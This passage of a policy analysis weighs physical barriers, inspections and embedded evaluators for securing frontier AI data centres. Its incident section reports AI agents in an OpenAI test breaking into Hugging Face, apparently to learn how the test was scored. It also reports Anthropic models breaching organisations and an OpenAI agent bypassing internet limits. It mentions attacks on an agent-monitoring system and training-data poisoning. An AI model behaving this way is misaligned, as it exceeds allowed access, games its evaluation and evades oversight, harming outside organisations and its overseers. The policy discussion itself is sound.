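If the 38 methods are classified by whole category, a fence is relevant to 10, vetting to 5 and neither to 23. If each method is classified separately, the figures are 8, 3 and 27. A fence around a data centre doesn't protect a laptop in a hotel room, for example, or stop an army that has decided to seize the building. Vetting staff doesn't help if the company's own leaders approve the access, or if an investor has a hold over the company.

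Suppliers are harder to classify. A tampered part can arrive at the gate with valid delivery papers, and a vetted technician may install it in good faith. The SL5 draft would have companies inspect critical parts, which would help with or without a fence.

Counting attack methods gives rare and common attacks equal weight, so RAND's scores for each method matter more than the count. RAND estimates that a standard operation by a leading state has at least a 60% chance of success with 18 of the methods. A fence is relevant to two of those, vetting to another two, and neither to the remaining 14.

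These scores are only a rough guide. They assume that the victim is an average technology company with basic security, and each covers a single step towards theft, though a real operation usually needs several. RAND also reports that its experts mostly agreed about digital attacks but gave widely varying answers about physical access, suppliers and human spies, so the estimates are weakest for the methods that barriers affect.

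Two rows in RAND's detailed scores suggest that ordinary barriers protect well against criminals but much less well against the states that most worry supporters of closure. RAND gives a crime syndicate a 40–60% chance of getting direct physical access to a sensitive system at a company with no exceptional precautions, but at most a 20% chance of defeating electronic locks, cameras and alarms where they exist. For a standard state operation both chances are 40–60%, and a top-priority operation has a more than 80% chance of defeating the locks and cameras. The two rows describe different attacks, so the comparison is loose.

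### A fence is worth more once the network is closed

An attacker who can't get through the door may try the network instead, so the value of a barrier depends on what other routes remain. Suppose an attacker has a chance *p* of succeeding by routes the barrier doesn't touch, and a chance *q* of succeeding in person. If the attacker tries everything and the routes are independent, the total chance of success is:

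*p* + *q*(1 − *p*)

A barrier that completely closed the physical route would reduce the attacker's chance of success by *q*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success through the network and *q* the chance through physical access. If *p* is 70% and *q* is 40%, the barrier removes 12 percentage points, and the attacker still succeeds 70% of the time. If the company had first cut *p* to 10%, the same barrier would remove 36 points and leave only 10%. These figures are invented, but whatever the values, a physical barrier removes more of the danger when the company has already isolated its network.

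Most sites are probably nearer the leaky end. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that long training runs regularly save checkpoints, which let the run restart after a failure but are also portable copies of the model. It finds that existing security standards don't protect these checkpoints well enough, and warns that an attacker who takes over the systems that manage the machines could spread across a whole cluster. A barrier around the data centre doesn't protect copies kept elsewhere, and Thiergart said in May 2025 that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, though she expected the practice to shrink.

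Isolation can also fail. RAND cites a finding by the security company ESET that 17 families of malicious software had used USB devices to reach isolated networks over 15 years. One of RAND's experts said that tests on secret government networks detected unintended communication with the internet about 300 times a year. The US standards agency's July 2026 draft does not require isolation everywhere. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, quotes the draft as calling for encryption, strict access management and "sometimes physical air-gapping" to protect training data.

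### What later work added

RAND's 2024 list covers only the theft of weights. Its July 2026 study of the theft of research ideas uses the same nine categories but lists 44 methods instead of 38. The five mostly digital categories at the top of the table account for 15 of these methods, down from 20 in the 2024 list. Physical access and the category that covers wiretaps have nine each, and human intelligence has seven.

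Many of the added methods work away from the data centre, so they strengthen the case for barriers less than they seem to. Someone can read a researcher's screen in a café or draw an idea out of a former employee. RAND reports that experts' top concern was human intelligence, including staff who let something slip at a conference. The study's main remedy is to divide up knowledge so that fewer people hold all of it, and a data centre fence does little to help with that.

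The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues also covers attacks hidden in training data, which RAND left out because they are rarely part of a theft. Someone could plant text or code on the public internet that corrupts a model once the company trains on it. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate area until it passes automated screening, with people reviewing suspicious items, but they concede that no known screening is good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

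Sabotage also changes how much danger a barrier removes, because a saboteur only has to break something. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* observes that frontier sites have fixed, known addresses, so an adversary can find and degrade them. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) argues that they have become more valuable targets for physical attack as American agencies come to rely on AI, and recommends that Congress set federal security rules. A fence keeps someone on foot away from the equipment in the yard, but it doesn't protect a distant substation or a cooling system that an attacker can reach online.

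### The known incidents, by route

Published cases mostly agree with the tally, though they come from many kinds of organisation and few involve frontier AI.

Attacks over networks, which don't require entering the victim's building, have had by far the widest reach. RAND's examples include the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders used a software supplier to get into Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and parts of the US government, including the Pentagon. In 2022 a criminal group breached the login company Okta and gained access to 366 companies.

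RAND also counts one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral leaked in early 2024. Both leaked from copies the companies had shared with outsiders, so data centre security made no difference.

In 2026 the attackers were sometimes AI systems. In July, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over the internet. An agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of its own actions. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August that the test involved about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents, of which about 700 joined the attack. The apparent aim was to find out how the test was scored.

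Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September an OpenAI agent got round the limits on its internet access during training and queried an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

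Nobody entered or left a server hall in these cases, so stricter rules on visitors would have changed nothing. The cases weren't thefts of weights, but an agent that can reach another company's computers might also be able to copy a model out. The remedy is to control connections, as the SL5 draft's isolated network would. Thiergart thinks strong containment could hold back a dangerous model for a while but could not hold a superintelligent one indefinitely.

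Insiders account for the best-documented espionage at AI companies. Linwei Ding copied Google's files to a personal account, and a former OpenAI engineer faces a pending charge of bugging a conference room. RAND adds older cases from other fields. Attackers posing as overnight cleaners at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London installed devices that recorded keystrokes, in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. The Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear programme reportedly needed several front companies to get one mechanic into the plant at Natanz. The plant's isolation and guards made the attack much harder, but a person with permission to enter still carried it in.

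Forced entry is rarer, but it happens. Thieves broke into a Chicago data centre, overpowered the guard and took thousands of dollars' worth of equipment, in the fourth break-in there in two years. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers entered data centres across the country and held at gunpoint any staff who resisted. Military fences can fail too, and Barnett and Wilson cite the 2025 intrusion at RAF Brize Norton, a British air base, where intruders reached important assets using relatively simple methods.

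The only broad statistic comes from public records of more than 20,000 American data breaches. RAND reports that almost 12% involved some physical element. Even if barriers had prevented all of these, about 88% of the breaches would still have happened. But the records cover all sorts of organisations, RAND warns that the source may define "physical" differently, and a state's best operations may never appear in them.

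Air attacks have so far done the most physical damage to data centres. That damage came in the March 2026 strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites, which no entry rule could have prevented.

### How barriers help indirectly

The tally understates the value of physical barriers, because digital defences also depend on keeping strangers away from the machines. RAND explains that someone with physical access to a computer can usually get at its data, even if the data is encrypted, for instance by leaving behind a device that later captures a password. Such devices can cost less than $200. The same is true of AI chips, so guarding the hall protects the encryption as well as the hardware.

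A wide yard and a shielded room also make it harder to pick up a computer's stray electrical signals. Researchers have used these signals to recover decryption keys from outside a room, with about $3,000 of equipment. Many experts think a whole model is too large to steal this way, but a stolen key could decrypt one.

A barrier also changes who can attempt a theft. RAND notes that a capable adversary can anonymously hire local criminals to get into a poorly guarded building, at almost no risk to itself. A well-guarded building requires trained agents, whom investigators can more easily trace to whoever sent them. A state may decide that the theft isn't worth the risk of being identified.

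Exit searches and the two-person rule make it harder for an insider to carry out a disk or open a rack unseen. They would not have stopped Ding, who moved files over a network.

A physical barrier helps much less in a shared building, where a rival may already be inside. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that short-term local contractors constantly swap servers in such buildings, and warns that an American company's models could be inches from a Chinese tenant's rack. Shared buildings make up more than 90% of public data centres but hold only about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. A frontier site with a single tenant has no rival tenants inside, but its operator still has to trust the contractors.

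### Slower repairs, fewer staff, fewer outside eyes

Routine repairs would take more people under the SL5 draft, perhaps three instead of one, but the extra labour looks affordable. At the American supercomputing centre's replacement rate of 0.45% a year, a site with 100,000 chips would replace 450 a year. If each replacement took two hours, the two extra people would add 1,800 hours of work, roughly one full-time job. If each repair also kept an eight-chip server out of use for an extra day, the site would lose about 0.01% of its annual capacity.

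Those assumptions favour closure, because they leave out cables, memory and power supplies and treat a failed server as if it never holds up the others. A fault in the power or cooling costs more, because it can stop the whole site while it waits for an electrician with the right clearance. If the servers and networks at a one-gigawatt site cost $26 billion, as in Epoch AI's model, and last five years, each idle day wastes about $14 million of equipment.

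Replacement parts could take longer to arrive than people. China makes many of the generators and transformers that data centres use, and TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a warning that China might delay shipments after an attack, especially if it thought the United States was close to superintelligence. A rule that accepts parts only from approved suppliers would leave fewer sources of substitutes, although closure doesn't cause the dependence on China.

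The effect on staff is harder to estimate. RAND expects its two highest levels of protection for research ideas to change how a company works, including by limiting travel and whom researchers may talk to. Trusting fewer people means fewer who could leak, but makes each of them more valuable to a recruiter. RAND's experts gave a top-priority state operation more than an 80% chance of success with bribery or extortion. RAND also explains that a spy rarely admits to being one, and can pose as someone who shares an employee's belief that the company should be more open. A very secretive company may lead its own staff to believe this.

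Outsiders also notice things that insiders miss. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on 16 July, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the company worked out only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face could see the attack because it happened on its own machines. If agents misbehaved inside a sealed network, there would be no outside victim to raise the alarm, and the company would have to rely on its own monitoring. This drawback comes more from isolating the network than from restricting physical entry, but a fully closed site would do both.

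### What figures would settle the question

Incident reports would help most if they recorded the route of attack, how far the attacker got and what stopped them. Failed attempts matter as much as successful ones, because an effective fence would leave only failed attempts to record. Operators could report to a shared body that published yearly totals without naming sites. They would first need a common vocabulary. The Foundation for American Innovation found none for events such as the theft of weights or tampering with a checkpoint, and recommends developing one.

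Such reports would still undercount the best attackers. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they know about never become public, and many intrusions go unnoticed for years. A low number of reported break-ins could mean that barriers work, that nobody has tried, or that nobody noticed.

Intrusion tests avoid part of that problem because the testers know what they attempted. Barnett and Wilson, who sell such tests, recommend combining physical and digital methods to see whether getting into one part of a site opens up another. The most informative approach would be to run the same tests before and after a site tightens its entry rules, and publish the success rate for each route. Those rates would give rough values for *p* and *q*, at least for attackers as skilled as the testers.

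Just 20 independent test attempts to reach a rack, if they all failed, would rule out a true success rate above about 14%, with 95% confidence. They would not rule out a 10% chance of success for a foreign intelligence service, which has more money and time than any testing firm and doesn't have to stop when a contract ends.

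## Who decides on entry, and who can overrule the decision

Someone has to decide who may enter a restricted site, and whoever can turn away a spy can usually turn away an auditor too. The four positions disagree about whether that refusal should ever be final. Existing regimes differ on five questions: who decides on entry, on what stated grounds, whether they publish the decision, who can challenge it, and whether any independent person, meaning someone who doesn't work for the site's operator, may enter against the operator's wishes.

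| Regime | Who decides | Stated grounds | Published? | Who can challenge it | Independent entry against the operator's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary private site | The owner, or a tenant under its lease | None needed | No | Staff and contractors, under their contracts | Police with a warrant; safety inspectors, for safety only |
| UK prohibited place | Parliament for defence and intelligence sites; a minister for others | Protecting the UK's safety or interests | The rules are public, but not always the site's name | Affected people, by judicial review; either House can annul a minister's regulations | The Act creates no such right, though other laws may |
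| Proposed US drone restriction | The FAA, when an operator applies | Aviation safety, people and property on the ground, national or homeland security | Presumably, since pilots need to know the boundary | Probably affected pilots, in a federal appeals court | Some approved drone pilots may cross after giving notice |
| Site on a US military base | The base commander | Security and good order | General rules, but not usually orders against individuals | The excluded person, in court, with poor odds | No general right |
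| Civil nuclear plant | The operator, under a security plan the state regulator approves | Legal tests of identity, record and reliability | The rules, but not the security plan | In the US, a worker refused a pass can seek a review | Yes, state inspectors |

The owner of an ordinary private site can refuse entry to almost anyone, but some officials can enter without the owner's consent. British workplace safety inspectors can do so to look for dangers. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that a safety inspector needs a warrant if the owner refuses, though the inspector can get one without evidence of a particular violation. These inspectors check wiring and fire exits and have no authority over records of AI training. A legislature that created AI inspectors would be extending this power to a new subject. In the United States, it would probably have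 to provide for warrants, because the courts have exempted only a few closely regulated trades.

Section 8 of the *National Security Act 2023* doesn't require a minister to consult the owner or neighbours before designating a prohibited place, and it sets no end date for the designation. The explanatory note to *The National Security (Prohibited Places) (Civil Nuclear) Regulations 2023* records that the government produced no full impact assessment because it foresaw no significant effect on businesses, charities or community bodies. An opponent could ask a court to review a designation, but British courts usually give ministers wide discretion on national security.

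The American drone proposal would require more of the site's operator. According to the National Law Review, the operator would have to describe nearby drone traffic, the site's weaknesses and the burden on other users of the airspace, and would already need to have guards and monitoring in place. Approval would have to be renewed at least every five years. Some pilots could cross the zone, apparently without the operator's consent, if they met the FAA's safety rules, broadcast their identity, notified the site and passed through quickly. A journalist might be able to fly over the site this way but couldn't hover to film.

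It is doubtful that a data centre could apply. In 2024 Congress removed the "other locations" category that might have covered one, so a data centre would now have to fit into one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors in the FAA's proposal, perhaps communications.

On a military base, the commander can overrule a company's decision about who may enter. Rachel Brawner was a cook for a private firm that ran a cafeteria at a naval gun factory in Washington. The Navy withdrew her pass on security grounds without giving her the details, and in *Cafeteria Workers v. McElroy* (1961) the Supreme Court held, five to four, that she had no right to a hearing. If an AI company leased land inside a base, the commander could bar one of its engineers in the same way.

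### Inspectors inside nuclear plants

Nuclear plants have armed guards and vetted staff, and they still have to admit outsiders whom the operator didn't choose.

An American nuclear power plant has a fenced "protected area" and, inside it, locked "vital areas" with the equipment that keeps the reactor safe. Anyone who wants to enter either type of area without an escort must pass identity and criminal record checks, a psychological assessment, and drug and alcohol tests. The operator decides whether to grant access, but it has to apply criteria set by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. The NRC also approves the site's security plan and stages mock attacks to test the guards.

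Since the late 1970s the NRC has stationed inspectors at nuclear plants, usually at least two at each operating site. Its regulations (10 CFR 50.70) require the operator to give them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have identified themselves and followed the security and radiation rules. The operator must also provide a rent-free office where nobody can watch or overhear the inspectors. Employees may not tell colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

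An inspector from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) goes through the same gates as everyone else at a nuclear plant, but the operator can't decide what the inspector looks at. The government vets the inspectors, bars them from owning shares in the companies they regulate, and moves them to another plant after at most seven years. Operators pay for much of the NRC's work through compulsory fees, so they can't withhold payment over a report they dislike.

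The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can fine an operator or order it to shut a reactor, with immediate effect if the danger is urgent. The operator can demand a hearing and then go to a federal appeals court. Most inspection reports are public, although the NRC withholds details of security weaknesses. Members of the public can petition the NRC to act against a plant, but it seldom grants their requests, and courts generally won't review a refusal. Some of these rules may change because a presidential order of May 2025 requires the NRC to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026.

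In Britain, inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) visit nuclear sites rather than being stationed at them. The Energy Act 2013 lets them enter at any reasonable time, or at any hour if there may be danger. They can take photographs and samples, require people to answer questions, and stop dangerous work, subject to an appeal to a tribunal. Sellafield is a prohibited place, but ONR's inspectors can still enter to check its safety and security. In October 2024 a court fined the company that runs Sellafield £332,500 for years of cyber-security failings, after a prosecution by ONR. The case should encourage supporters of restricted access, because an outside inspector exposed weaknesses that the site's management had left in place.

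Resident inspectors also miss problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the lid of the reactor vessel, although inspectors had been on site for years. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had let the plant keep running past a proposed shutdown date, largely to limit the cost to its owner. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, a former security manager warned the NRC in 2007 that guards were sleeping on duty. The NRC passed the complaint to the operator, which found no proof. The NRC acted after a guard filmed his colleagues asleep and a television station obtained the video. Strict security rules might have stopped the guard from filming.

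The nuclear model is harder to copy because an American company needs no licence to train a frontier model, whereas a reactor can't run without a licence that the NRC can revoke. Belfield's proposed condition on buying advanced chips would create similar leverage. Under the proposal, auditors would at first receive anonymised reports of how companies used their data centres, and inspectors might later visit to check that the chips matched the reports and hadn't been tampered with.

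The other difference is that a reactor inspector can see a fault such as a corroded pipe, while racks of servers look the same whatever they are computing. AI inspectors would therefore need access to accounts and records as well as the building. The number of inspectors needn't be a problem, since two at each of the 99 data centres that Epoch AI tracks would come to 198 people.

### What the law and the accord can reach

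The European Commission has binding powers over companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce demands for documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to the source code. It can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and it can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

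The AI Act's articles on general-purpose models give officials powers over documents and models, but no right to enter a data centre. EU product rules allow on-site inspections, and these might apply if the Commission were supervising a finished product such as a chatbot, but they wouldn't give a European official the right to enter a data centre in Tennessee.

The EU also has a code of practice for these developers, which calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code doesn't define "appropriate" and that evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time.

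Illinois's SB 315 relies on audits, and an auditor can examine a company's safety policies and test results without entering a data centre. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups the bill with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as transparency bills that Anthropic supported. Amodei argued in June that transparency was no longer enough. He wants compulsory testing by qualified outsiders and a government agency that can block or withdraw a dangerous model, much as the FAA can ground an aircraft. The agency could overrule a company's decision to release a model, but not its decision to refuse someone entry.

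President Trump signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments, and the accord creates no legal duty. Each company promises to control and monitor its models, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and report to an independent committee of its board.

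The accord's commitments, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, concern the behaviour of models and include no right to enter a data centre. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor. The signatories concede that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

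### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies have voluntarily promised the deepest access so far. On 12 September Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. The proposal's wording is close to the NRC's rule, but no law requires companies to grant this access.

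Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

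In October Anthropic went further with METR, the non-profit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic has given up any veto over METR's findings, but it can still require narrow redactions. METR may question these in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators get less access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish.

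Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison fits the daily work, but a bank can't dismiss its inspectors, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access by ending the agreement. METR also has more freedom to publish than American bank inspectors, whose findings are normally confidential.

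OpenAI announced a scheme on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It linked the scheme to the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and promised access to some training data, source code and unreleased models. Assessors will get far less access than employees. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that no assessor gets access to the company's internal messages, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff,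 that no standard for such schemes exists yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm. The blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* praises the choice of assessors but observes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was the main job Amodei had described. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the assessors' teams.

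Even limited access can reveal problems. On 22 October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and had found several new weaknesses. Since getting desks at Anthropic, METR has also published reviews of two sections of the company's August risk report. It had reviewed earlier Anthropic reports from outside the company, so the new reviews don't yet show what the extra access adds.

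None of these arrangements is known to include entry to a server hall. METR's desks are in Anthropic's offices. At Colossus 1, which Anthropic uses but SpaceXAI owns, a METR evaluator would presumably need permission from SpaceXAI, which has no agreement with METR. Access to accounts and staff is nearly useless for counting chips.

### What each position could accept

People who want sites closed to outsiders could accept the nuclear model, in which the state vets the inspectors, who go through the same checks as the staff and keep security weaknesses out of public reports. They would worry more about private evaluators with laptops, because each evaluator's organisation becomes a target for attackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and had later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

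Supporters of guaranteed entry would regard the nuclear model as a minimum. The accord and OpenAI's scheme don't meet it, because a company can refuse the assessor access. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections can often replace technical checks that nobody can yet perform, and that the same methods could help a government regulate its own companies. But a government's own inspectors wouldn't reassure a rival state, so an international agreement would also need foreign or jointly chosen inspectors.

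Residents and civil liberties groups might accept a sealed hall if the restrictions around it were published and time-limited, like the drone proposal's five-year approvals. They would want inspectors to report on power, water and accidents, and they would have reason to oppose a prohibited place that nobody had named. METR's right to publish gives them little of this information because its reports are about AI models.

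Critics of concentrated power would probably find METR's arrangement more useful than a chip count, but would object that Anthropic can end it at will. State inspectors would not depend on Anthropic's consent, but a government that was abusing AI would also control the inspectors. The NRC is formally an independent agency, yet in June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said he had been given no cause. These critics could accept state inspectors more easily if private evaluators, courts and the legislature each had separate access to the records.

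### What a trial would have to show

A trial of resident inspectors needs a site whose operator can't cancel it when it becomes awkward. The US government could arrange this by writing a right of entry into the lease for a data centre on Energy Department land. Two inspectors could then work there for a year under a rule like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's.

Inspectors' right of entry has to hold even when the operator objects. A trial could test this by telling managers to refuse entry on days the inspectors don't know in advance. It would record how long the inspectors took to reach the racks and who settled the dispute.

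The inspectors also have to be able to find faults, which a separate team could test by planting some, such as missing chips, an unlogged training run or an executive's unrecorded use of a new model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses checks for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared computers, so one planted fault might be a room missing from the plans. If the team planted 59 independent, equally difficult faults and the inspectors found them all, the organisers could be 95% confident that the inspectors would miss fewer than one in 20 faults of that kind. Faults that a hostile government had spent years hiding might be much harder to find.

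Security should be tested separately. A penetration tester could take an inspector's place, with the same pass and accounts, and try to steal a dummy file the size of a model's weights. If the tester succeeded where an ordinary employee would have failed, supporters of closure would have the evidence they currently lack. The organisers should also publish how many working hours the inspections took and how often the operator and the inspectors disagreed over redactions.
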